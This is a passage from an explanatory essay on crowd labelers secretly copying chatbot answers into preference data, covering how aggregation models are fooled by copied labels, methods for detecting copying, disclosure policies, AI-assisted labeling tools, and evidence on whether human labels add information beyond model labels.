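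Two copiers in a panel of five are enough to cause the same failure. Three honest labelers could outvote them, and a majority vote would be right on 87% of items. But if the Dawid-Skene model starts from that vote, it gradually raises the copiers' estimated accuracy to 100% and ends up right on only 80%. This happens because the copiers always agree with each other, as two excellent labelers would under the model.

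Adding some trusted labels doesn't help much either. GLAD and MACE can both use known answers. Suppose experts label 50 items out of 1,000 and find the copiers right on only 40. On the other 950, the model still infers that the chatbot's answer is correct, so the copiers' estimated accuracy falls only to 99%. When both honest labelers disagree with the copiers on one of these 950 items, the model still gives odds of more than 250,000 to 1 in the copiers' favour.

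Even with the correct accuracies, 80% for each copier and 75% for each honest labeler, a model that assumes labelers err independently counts the chatbot's answer three times. It gives the copiers an 88% chance of being right on the disputed items, when the real figure is 31%.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give a more extreme example with three language models as labelers, two of which tend to vote together. For one pattern of votes, assuming that the labelers vote independently gives a label a probability of 96.8%, although its real probability is 3.8%. They also prove that, in some cases, methods that assume independence keep making a fixed share of errors however many labelers vote, while a method that accounts for the dependence becomes almost always right as more are added.

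### Modelling dependence between labelers

The repair that Balasubramanian and colleagues propose is the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. For votes of 0 or 1, it says that

log P(votes | true label) = constant + the sum of h × vote over all labelers + the sum of W × vote × vote over all pairs of labelers

Each labeler has their own h, and each pair has its own W, which is positive if the two tend to vote 1 together. If the W values are the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for repeated opinions. If the W values depend on the true label, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about that label.

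Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with six language models as judges, including two from Anthropic and two from Meta. It was more accurate than a weighted vote that treated the judges as independent. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% at judging whether a passage answered a question, from 72% to 79% at identifying toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% at checking summaries.

This flexibility requires more labelers per item. When three labelers each choose between two labels, there are eight possible patterns of votes, and the frequencies of those patterns supply seven independent numbers. The Dawid-Skene model has seven unknowns, but the more flexible Ising model has 13, so no amount of data from three labelers could determine them all. The Ising model needs at least five labelers, who supply 31 numbers for its 31 unknowns. Six labelers supply 63 numbers for 43 unknowns.

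Human crowds pose a different problem because each person labels only some of the items. The 227 labelers in the preference dataset form 25,651 pairs. With four labels per comparison, the average pair labeled only about 2.4 of the same comparisons, far too few to estimate how their votes are related.

### Finding the copiers

Researchers who combine facts from websites had to deal with copying long before chatbots. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Two of the sources copy a third, and the majority vote is wrong about three of the five people.

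Their method uses shared mistakes to detect copying. A person has one real employer and many possible wrong ones, so two sources that give the same wrong answer probably didn't make the mistake independently. Suppose independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, a copier copies 80% of its values, and each question has ten possible wrong answers. One shared mistake then multiplies the odds of copying by 40, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

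Preference labels provide weaker evidence because, with only A and B to choose from, any two people who are wrong give the same wrong answer. The factor of 40 drops to about 4. Dong and colleagues' method formally requires more than one possible false value.

The method also needs an estimate of which answers are mistakes, so it alternates between estimating the truth and estimating who copied. In the panel of five, the estimated truth is the chatbot's answer, so the copiers appear to share no mistakes. If their estimated error rate is zero, their perfect agreement is no longer evidence of copying.

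A requester could get around this by measuring how often supervised labelers agree. If honest pairs agree on 62.5% of items, as in the example, a pair would agree on 20 items in a row only about once in 12,000 cases. Labelers who copy from a chatbot would be harder to spot if its answers vary. Checking for copying also takes a lot of computation. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that it can slow the search for true values by a factor of 10 to 100.

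Another option is to sort labelers into groups. In *Mining Collective Intelligence in Diverse Groups* (2013), Qi, Aggarwal and colleagues infer the groups from the answers, without fixing their number in advance, and then estimate each group's reliability. This handles cases where many sources draw on one origin, which methods that compare sources in pairs can miss.

Grouping would fix the panel of five by treating the three copiers as one source, which leaves three independent sources. The chatbot agrees with each honest labeler on 65% of items, and the honest labelers agree with each other on 62.5%. Only accuracies of 80% for the chatbot and 75% for each honest labeler produce those rates, apart from the mirror image of 20% and 25%, so the requester recovers the right figures without any trusted labels. With only one honest labeler, there would be two sources and no unique solution.

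Grouping similar labelers can discount sincere agreement. Qi and colleagues designed their model for objective facts and contrast it with work on individual preferences. When labelers are judging preferences, three who sincerely like short answers could end up in one group, and their three opinions would count as one. It may be impossible to tell from the labels alone whether labelers share a taste or used the same chatbot.

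### Adding the chatbot's own answers

The requester can distinguish the two more easily if it knows what the chatbot would have said. But adding the chatbot as another labeler, which GLAD allows, makes matters worse in a model that assumes labelers are independent, because the chatbot's answer then counts four times.

The model needs to treat the chatbot as a source that people may copy from. For a labeler who copies on some items, one of the naive strategies that Zhang and colleagues describe, this means

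P(label = k) = (1 − λ) × C(t, k) + λ × (1 if the chatbot chose k, otherwise 0)

where λ (lambda) is the share of labels the labeler copies and C is the confusion matrix for their own judgments. The first step of expectation-maximization then has to estimate where each label came from as well as the true label. If a labeler copies half the time, and honest labels match the chatbot's on 65% of items, a matching label has about a 61% chance of being a copy. A label that differs from the chatbot's must be the labeler's own.

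To estimate λ, the requester needs to know how often the labeler would agree with the chatbot without copying. If that rate is 65% and the labeler agrees on 86% of items, then λ is (0.86 − 0.65) / 0.35, or 60%. But the labeler might instead copy nothing and have tastes close to the chatbot's.

Honest people often agree closely with a model. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people classified 1,150 documents, and each agreed more with two language models than with the other people. In the panel of five, an honest labeler likewise agrees with the chatbot on 65% of items and with the other honest labeler on 62.5%. This happens whenever the chatbot is more accurate than the average person.

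The most informative items are those where the chatbot disagrees with the consensus of careful people. An honest labeler is right on about 75% of these, while one who copies every answer from the chatbot is right on none. The requester needs other honest labelers or trusted labels to find such items, which become rarer as chatbots improve. Collecting 20 of them takes about 100 items if the chatbot is 80% accurate and about 2,000 if it is 99% accurate.

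The requester also needs answers from the chatbot that the labelers used, as it does for conditioned correlated agreement. There appears to be no published test of this kind of mixture model on delegated preference labels.

### When the ordinary model is enough

The panel of five is a hard case because the same people label every item. In a large crowd with random assignment, few items will have two copiers if few people copy. With four labels per item, 5% of items have at least two copiers if 10% of the crowd copies, and 35% do if 30% copies. At the 10% rate, a copier's labels are mostly compared with honest ones, so the Dawid-Skene model can estimate the copier's accuracy roughly correctly. Random assignment is therefore a simple safeguard. Even then, the model can perform poorly when people copy a strong chatbot, as it did with GPT-4 in Zhang and colleagues' simulations.

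The ordinary model also works if delegators use chatbots that make different mistakes. Suppose the three copiers in the panel each consult a separate chatbot, all 80% accurate and with independent errors. The best weighted vote would then be right on 93% of items, compared with 80% when they share one chatbot. This might satisfy a requester who only wants correct labels, but one who wants human opinions would still have three labels that came from chatbots.

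It is uncertain how much the copied answers differ. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that small choices, such as the prompt's wording or the model, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Labelers who phrase their questions differently may therefore get different answers even from the same chatbot. But Balasubramanian and colleagues' gains from modelling dependence suggest that the errors of current models overlap a good deal, even when the models come from different companies.

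Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking for leftover correlation before relying on a model that assumes independence. In the fitted model for the panel of five, each of the two honest labelers is 65% accurate. If their errors were independent, they should agree on 54.5% of items (0.65² + 0.35²), but they agree on 62.5%. Conditioned correlated agreement rewards this same surplus of eight percentage points. If the two labelers had 200 or more items in common, the requester could usually distinguish the surplus from chance.

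## The case for allowing language-model help openly

To correct statistically for copied labels, a requester needs to know which chatbot a labeler consulted and what it answered. The requester could learn both by allowing chatbots openly or by building one into the labeling page. People who favour this approach see secrecy as the problem, because requesters can't correct for a model's influence if they don't know about it. Open use would also keep honest labelers from losing work when a reviewer mistakes their writing for a machine's.

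More researchers accept some language-model help than support a total ban. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 61 of 120 respondents described situations in which some help would be acceptable, while 14 ruled it out. The most common example was polishing language, which 22 respondents mentioned. Ten mentioned factual tasks, ten checking drafts that a model had written, and six help for non-native speakers.

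### Why labelers keep quiet

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied freelancers and the clients who hire them. About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work. Of the 41 they interviewed, 16 mentioned it only if a client asked, and five preferred to disclose it from the start. Most of those who kept quiet thought of AI as ordinary office software and weren't afraid of the client's reaction. Nearly two-thirds of freelancers believed clients could usually recognise AI work anyway, but clients were much less sure.

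Without clear rules, freelancers looked for hints in a job's terms. One said that a request for 500 spreadsheet tasks by the next Wednesday was "a clear green light for AI". Labeling jobs can contain similar hints. In the survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Unpaid waiting gives workers a strong reason to work fast when a task arrives.

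Bans are also harder on some labelers than others. A person who judges answers well but writes English slowly may need a grammar checker or translation tool to finish a critique on time, but OpenAI's rule for its reviewers forbids both.

Writing the rules down doesn't guarantee that people will understand them. Hwang and colleagues showed 100 freelancers policies that real clients had written. The freelancers thought restrictive policies allowed more AI use than the clients intended, and permissive policies less. Some of the "no AI" policies did allow AI for drafting or administrative work. Freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. Under a ban, they often reasoned that disclosure would only confirm their misconduct. These are stated intentions, and freelance clients usually want a finished product rather than the freelancer's opinion. But a labeler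 who has broken a ban has the same reason not to disclose it.

### Disclosure without penalty

The simplest design is to ask labelers whether they used a model and pay them the same either way. Hwang and colleagues suggest asking for more detail as the model does more of the work. Proofreading would need no disclosure, modest help a brief note, and substantial help a description of the process. Full automation might need approval in advance. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest recording which tool people used, what kind of help it gave and how much they relied on it.

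Truthful disclosure would distinguish labelers who copy a chatbot from those who share its tastes, which statistics alone can't do. But the denials in the survey about drones and privacy suggest that labelers may not tell the truth even when they have nothing to lose by it. More encouragingly, nine of the 44 researchers in the Velutharambath survey who had noticed model use said that workers had volunteered the information.

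Pay is also hard to set when help is allowed. If assisted labels earn the full rate, a labeler can copy every label from a model, admit it and still be paid as if they had done the work. If assisted labels earn less, labelers again have a reason to hide the help. Whether an assisted label is worth the full rate depends on why the requester wanted a person to do the labeling.

### What the human label is for

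Coyne distinguishes three roles that human labelers can play. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning their choice counts because they represent the public. The example questions below are Coyne's, and the last column applies the roles to delegation.

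| Role of the label | Example question | What the requester loses if labelers copy a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Little, if the chatbot applies the designers' guidelines well |
| Evidence about facts | Is the model's advice on a medicine's dose correct? | Independent opinions, because many labelers may repeat one error |
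| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | The respondents themselves, in exchange for a forecast of their views |
| Authority of the public | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | The public's say in the decision |

InstructGPT clearly used labelers to extend its designers' own judgment. The designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Designers who use labels this way can overrule any label they dislike. A chatbot that applies their guidelines accurately is a legitimate and much cheaper substitute for a labeler.

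On factual questions, a chatbot may be more accurate than the labeler. But the requester can discount repeated opinions only if it knows which ones came from the same chatbot.

When labels carry authority, a model can't replace the person. Coyne argues that labelers gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to give their choices weight. Even a perfect prediction of someone's vote isn't their vote, and a chatbot can't consent for them. A labeler could still ask a model for background information, much as a juror listens to an expert witness, and then decide alone.

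Coyne also warns about developers who advertise independent human judgment while steering the results themselves, because this makes the labelers appear partly responsible for harm. Labels secretly copied from a language model can create a similar false impression even when the developer is honest.

Coyne recommends separate labeling processes for questions that call for different roles. A requester could divide its rules on model help the same way, allowing help on questions about doses and banning it on questions about offence. Labelers would then have several sets of rules to follow, and Hwang's results suggest they would misread some of those rules.

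### Help inside the labeling tool

Some evidence suggests that labelers with good tools can judge comparisons they would judge poorly alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the AI company Skywork collected preference labels for its reward models. Labelers could use search engines and leading language models, but they couldn't leave the labeling entirely to a model and remained responsible for the final choice. They had to search the web to check facts and have a model run any code whose correctness was in question.

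To test how much this help mattered, the team had the same labelers work on three similar sets of comparisons with different levels of support, then measured how much each set improved a reward model.

| What the labelers had | Reward model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a model-written description of the task and guidance for judging it | 72.1 |
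| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The first gain could be noise, since the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier check. The last gain is much larger, and labelers who merely copied a model probably couldn't have produced it, because labels from models alone added only 0.1 points in a related test. But the labelers may have used better models than the ones in that test. Several of the benchmarks also measure correctness, so the result supports allowing model help on questions of fact more than on questions of taste.

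When a task requires interpretation, a model's suggestions can replace the labeler's judgment. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 labelers tagged quotations from community conversations with themes. In the main test, five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Labelers who saw no suggestions applied 40% of the tags that GPT-4 proposed. Labelers who saw GPT-4's tags applied 81 to 87% of them, even when the page said that they came from AI. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made labelers more confident.

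The model's suggestions also changed the findings. The number of quotations tagged with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19. GPT-4's accuracy score, measured against the labelers' tags, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although its tags had not changed. A requester who tests a model on labels that the model suggested will therefore overrate it.

The harm from deferring to an AI is easier to see when a right answer exists. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, then had 2,784 people check them. People caught 82% of the misspelled figures but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. People sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. When people had to type in the right figure after rejecting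 a suggestion, they rejected fewer, so a labeling tool should make disagreeing as easy as agreeing.

Labelers' accuracy also depends on what the tool displays. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of an assistant at Google DeepMind. Labelers recruited through Prolific checked sentences written by Gemini, and the analysis focused on those the assistant was unsure about. The best version displayed search results and quoted evidence but no verdict. It raised labelers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on items where the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and made no significant difference where it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it where the verdict was wrong.

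The evidence also stopped helping in a later round, when the labelers had improved with practice. The version with reasoning, verdict and confidence left them less accurate than no assistance. A requester would need to keep testing its tool as its labelers improve.

Another design has labelers choose before they see the model's verdict, lets them revise afterward, and logs both choices. Jain and colleagues cite research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. The requester can keep the first, unaided label when it wants the labeler's own opinion, and can compare the two choices to see how each labeler uses advice.

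Suppose a labeler working alone is right on 75 of 100 comparisons and the model on 80, with independent errors. They disagree on 35 comparisons. The model is right on 20 of those and the labeler on 15.

| How the labeler responds to disagreement | Final number right |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 75 |
| Always switches | 80 |
| Switches on 14 of the 20 and 5 of the 15 | 84 |
| Switches on 16 of the 20 and 12 of the 15 | 79 |

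Only the third labeler improves on the model. The last one does slightly worse than the model alone and costs a hundred times as much. The requester can tell these labelers apart by using some items whose answers it knows.

But the log can't prove that the first choice was unaided, because a labeler in a hurry can still ask a different chatbot before clicking. Labelers who want help to do the work better have no reason to hide it once help is built in, but those who want to avoid the work still do.

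### Sending only some items to people

A requester can route items, sending some to people and the rest to a model, to avoid paying human prices for labels the model would get right. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) applies routing to preference labels. It trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and model labels, then chooses the mixture with the best predicted performance. In the paper's tests, a mixture worked better than either kind of label alone.

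Jain and colleagues used a simpler rule for checking facts. They ran their AI checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote of unaided labelers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the labelers were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people the search results and evidence raised it to 91.3%. They picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

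If each item needs five human labels at $1 each, labeling the 280 sentences costs $1,400 and yields a net gain of about 67 correct answers, or about $21 per additional correct answer. Having people label all 1,918 sentences would cost $9,590 and give a worse result than the checker alone.

Routing is used commercially. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an e-commerce data-labeling system that sends easy items to a model for a quick answer, harder ones to a model that reasons at length, and items that neither handles reliably to people. The paper treats the human verdict as correct but notes that people can disagree, especially about subjective rules.

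A model's confidence is less useful for routing preference comparisons. A model can be confident even when people are divided or most would choose the other answer, and the router would never send them that comparison. The requester could check for this by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases. Routing also makes secret copying more harmful, because people receive the items on which chatbots are least reliable.

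### Model labels under written principles

If the requester only wants to extend its designers' judgment, it can openly replace labelers with a model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback does this by having a language model rank the answers. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of this method, designers write principles and a model applies them. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks, at much lower cost.

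People can still have authority under this method if they choose the principles. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group, rather than the designers, chooses them. The model then applies those principles to individual cases, much as officials apply laws that a legislature has passed. This partly answers the objection that a model can't consent for anyone, although the group has no direct say in how the model interprets the principles.

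Anthropic trains Claude using both written principles and paid workers. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution* has "a crucial role in our training process". According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the principles during training to critique and revise its own answers, so the company doesn't rely solely on human feedback. But Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that some training data for its Claude 4 models came from data-labeling services and paid contractors. *Anthropic*, a third-party summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists preference selection among the tasks the company gives crowd workers.

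Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also proposes giving labelers AI assistance and combining their labels with those of models. It warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant. Jain and colleagues note that even when models do the rating, developers use human input to train those models and human judgments to evaluate them.

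A developer who works this way needs fewer human labels, but each one matters more. If labelers secretly copy a chatbot's answers for the labels used to test an AI rater, the test may miss the biases it was meant to reveal.

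## Whether human labels contain what model labels lack

A human label is worth its price only if it improves the requester's estimate of what other careful people think, beyond what cheap model labels already provide. This improvement, the human surplus, is what the requester should pay for when it exists. If it is zero, the requester loses little beyond the overpayment from delegation, and no payment rule based on labels could make honest work pay better than copying. Labels that carry authority are an exception, because the person's choice counts even if a model could predict it. Zhang and colleagues found a surplus in the conditional correlations they measured, but their strongest model was GPT-4.

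### How alike model-written answers are

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, the summaries that the detector classed as machine-written kept more of the essential keywords than human ones. Earlier research had found that keyword retention tracks people's ratings of quality. But the machine-written summaries were also more similar to one another, with a homogeneity score of 45.6%, against 27.1% for human summaries. This gap is probably somewhat inflated, because a detector trained on ChatGPT's prose picks out texts that share ChatGPT's style.

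Different chatbots also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

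Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, since answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that addressed the same prompt but expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8, the level Jiang's team had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Of the 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer's team collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river.

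Neither team collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know how much more varied people's answers would have been. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. Labelers who paste in the task and take the first reply will therefore produce more uniform text than those who ask for something unusual.

### Models share their mistakes

For preference labels, what matters is whether models make the same choices. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons with a recorded right answer. Each model was right on 91 to 93% of them, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts that correlation, ρ (rho), into an equivalent number of independent judges:

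equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For these three models the result is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. If three labelers consult chatbots from three different companies, the requester may get little more than one opinion. Ten votes from weaker models (five open-weight models, each prompted in two ways) had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

Part of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong on 4% of items, three models that were each right about 96% of the time and erred independently would appear to be 92% accurate, with a correlation of about 0.43. But other work also suggests that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that models' errors become more alike as capability increases. In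 *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automated judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, even when the researchers switched to the vendors' higher tiers.

Better models therefore leave people fewer errors to correct, but a second model becomes less useful for finding the errors that remain. A person who makes different mistakes can still help. For example, people might catch models' bias towards their own answers, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) lists among the known faults of model judges. *Great Models Think Alike* warns that growing similarity could make judges favour other models that resemble them. Preference data consists largely of comparisons between model-written answers, so this bias could affect much of it.

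### Where people disagree

Hossain's team also ran the three models on 300 safety comparisons, where they matched the recorded labels only 71% of the time on average. That leaves much more room for human judgment than the first test did.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and another 25 judge each of 500 pairs, then compared the averages with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. The models' scores followed human opinion less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality.

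Some of that drop would happen with any rater, because small errors are enough to reorder answers that are nearly equal in quality. A fairer test would hold out one of the 25 people and check whether that person's accuracy fell by the same amount. If it did, the drop would probably be due more to the difficulty of the comparisons than to the models.

The clearest evidence that real people's answers add information comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that models predicted individuals' values in 63 countries less accurately than a simple demographic table did. Models also predict some people better than others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to spend a limited budget of human labels when accuracy varies in this way. Their method spends the budget mainly on the people whom the model predicts worst and on a group that the requester chooses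 to prioritise.

With true labels for 20% of comparisons and model labels for the rest, the method closed 75 to 86% of the gap between training on model labels alone and training on true labels alone. However, those training tests used synthetic personas instead of real people. The result suggests that a small, well-chosen set of human labels could close much of the gap, but it doesn't show which real groups need those labels.

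### Can a model pass as one of the crowd?

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, present evidence against a surplus, at least for some tasks. They tested whether GPT-4o mini could replace a person in a group of labelers without changing how much the group agreed:

1. Measure agreement within a group of people with Krippendorff's α (alpha), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.
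2. Replace one person's labels with the model's and measure α again. Repeat for every person in the group and average the results.
3. Compare two separate groups of people to see how much α varies naturally, and use that to set a margin for differences too small to matter.
4. Test whether the change that the model causes lies within the margin.

The fourth step reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the model makes a difference. A low p-value is therefore evidence that it makes no difference.

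The data were film ratings from MovieLens, with 19 people per group, and judgments of whether political statements on PolitiFact were true, with 43 people per group.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| α with people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| α with the model replacing one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| α with random labels replacing one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
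| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

He and colleagues conclude that the model can pass as a person on MovieLens but not on PolitiFact. They suggest that film ratings follow widely shared opinions, while fact-checking draws on each person's knowledge and politics. On PolitiFact, the model also avoided "true" and "false" and stayed near the middle of the scale.

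The MovieLens result is sound, though limited, but the PolitiFact failure doesn't show that the model differs from people. Replacing a person with the model changed α by only 0.002. With 43 people in the group and very little agreement among them, replacing one person hardly affects α, wherever the new labels come from. The margin also varied so much between runs (0.034, give or take 0.030) that it was probably close to zero in some of them, and almost nobody could have passed in those runs. Random labels came closer to passing than the model did.

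People can also have something to add even when a model blends in with them. The 80% accurate chatbot in the earlier example would blend in easily, because it agrees with honest labelers slightly more often than they agree with one another. But the honest labelers still agree with one another more often than the chatbot's answers can explain. He's test also replaces only one person at a time. If half the group copied the same model, agreement would rise and opinions would vary less.

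### Labels that are not settled preferences

Another argument against a surplus is that some human labels don't reflect a preference at all. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If a label records only a passing impulse, the requester loses little when a chatbot supplies the label instead.

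Some people in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets rated the same or very similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, ratings of near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across all the pairs with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

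Excluding the least consistent labelers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts about whether the prompt was harmful. Labelers who were more consistent than average also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the others did, so the inconsistency is more than random noise around a shared opinion.

Part of this has a less troubling explanation. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict labelers over thoughtful ones. Removing the same number of people at random would also change some majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

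Their argument, which was not about delegation, has mixed implications for it. An honest person who finds two answers equally good may well choose A one day and B another, and that inconsistency is informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, which the Bradley-Terry formula translates into a score gap of 1.1. A chatbot that chose A 95% of the time would produce a gap of 2.9 for the same closely matched answers.

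Consistent labels may be a sign that a labeler used a model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked an open-weight model, Qwen-3-32B, to judge each comparison 32 times while varying the order of the answers. On average, 91.9% of its votes on helpfulness and 88.1% of its votes on summaries matched its majority choice. A labeler who copied such a model's answers would look like a person with firm opinions.

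Filtering for consistency could therefore increase the share of labelers who delegate. If 10% of labelers delegate, and the filter removes half of the honest labelers but none of the delegators, the delegators' share rises to 18%, roughly the level at which copied labels reversed the majority in the first example.

### Training on human, model and mixed labels

The most direct test is to train reward models on each kind of label. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. They had Gemini 3 Flash label the same comparisons, and it agreed with the visitor's vote on 68% of them. They trained small reward models and tested how well each predicted people's votes on difficult, specialised prompts.

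A reward model trained on 45,000 human votes did better than one trained on 110,000 Gemini labels. Training on both sets together was better than training on Gemini's labels alone, but no better than training on the human votes alone.

This result is the best evidence of a surplus in human labels over those of a fairly recent model. Two equally reliable labelers would show the same 68% agreement if each matched the majority view 80% of the time and erred independently. In that case, 110,000 Gemini labels should have been more useful than 45,000 human votes. They weren't, so either Gemini was less reliable or it repeated the same kinds of error, which more data can't average out. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the researchers measured loss, which penalises overconfidence. Gemini's labels could have made the reward model overconfident about close calls even where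 it ranked the answers correctly.

The mixture of human and Gemini labels gave the best result of all once the team stopped weighting every label equally. Their method trains a reward model, calculates how a small change in each training example's weight would affect the model's predictions on 3,000 trusted comparisons, adjusts the weights and repeats. The same method mostly repaired the damage from mixing in 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. It doesn't require knowing who supplied each label, so it might also reduce the harm from delegation, but the requester must be able to trust the 3,000 comparisons.

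Banerjee and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to models, partly because they compared equal budgets. They assumed a human example costs $1.30 and a model-made one costs one or two cents. For training a chatbot to be helpful, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 model-made ones. The model-made data did as well or better at every budget where they tried both, up to $1,000.

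With 10,000 human examples, which cost $13,000, human data overtook the best result from model-made data on helpfulness for two of the three chatbots. On summarization, human data never caught up, and mixing the two sources didn't help either. One chatbot's summaries beat a reference summary 72% of the time after training on model-made data, 59% after training on human data, and 52 to 56% after training on mixtures.

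These figures are weaker evidence about labels than they appear. The model-made data included new conversations as well as new labels, so the labeler wasn't the only difference between the two sources. Another model judged which summaries and replies were better, and it may have shared the preferences of the model that labeled the training data. The human datasets also varied in quality. One used preferences inferred from Reddit scores, and training on it made the chatbots worse.

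The two experiments fit together if human labels contain more information about people, but not enough to justify their price for every purpose.

Human labels may be most valuable for correcting model labels. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, uses a small number of human labels to estimate and remove the bias in a large set of model labels. The results were competitive with those from training on human labels alone, and the correction helped most where the model labels differed most from human preferences. But if some of the supposedly human labels are copies of model labels, the correction will underestimate the bias.

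No published experiment appears to have replaced a growing share of genuine human preference labels with labels secretly copied from a language model and measured how the reward model changed. Driss and colleagues added model labels to human ones, whereas delegation replaces human labels with model labels.

### Tasks where a surplus probably remains

When a comparison has a checkable answer, the information that human labels add to model labels is already small and probably shrinking. The best models in Hossain's test missed fewer than one item in ten, and an unaided labeler would often miss the same ones. People are still useful for catching errors that models share, particularly if they can search for evidence or run code.

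For summaries, delegation may improve average quality, and Banerjee's results give no reason to pay people for ordinary summarization data. Human summaries add variety, which matters if the requester wants to know what different people consider important.

The case for human labels is strongest for open-ended answers, matters of taste and questions about what a particular community finds acceptable. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with Arena voters 68% of the time and failed to replace their votes, which supports this view. Human labels probably also add more when they come from people whose views models predict badly. But Gemini 3 Flash is one of Google's lighter models, and a stronger one might reduce the difference between human and model labels.

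### Measuring the surplus in a dataset

A requester can use its own data to measure how much information human labels contain that model labels lack. It has two supervised people independently label the same sample of comparisons, and it collects labels for that sample from the best models available. It then tests whether the first person's label helps predict the second person's once the model labels are known.

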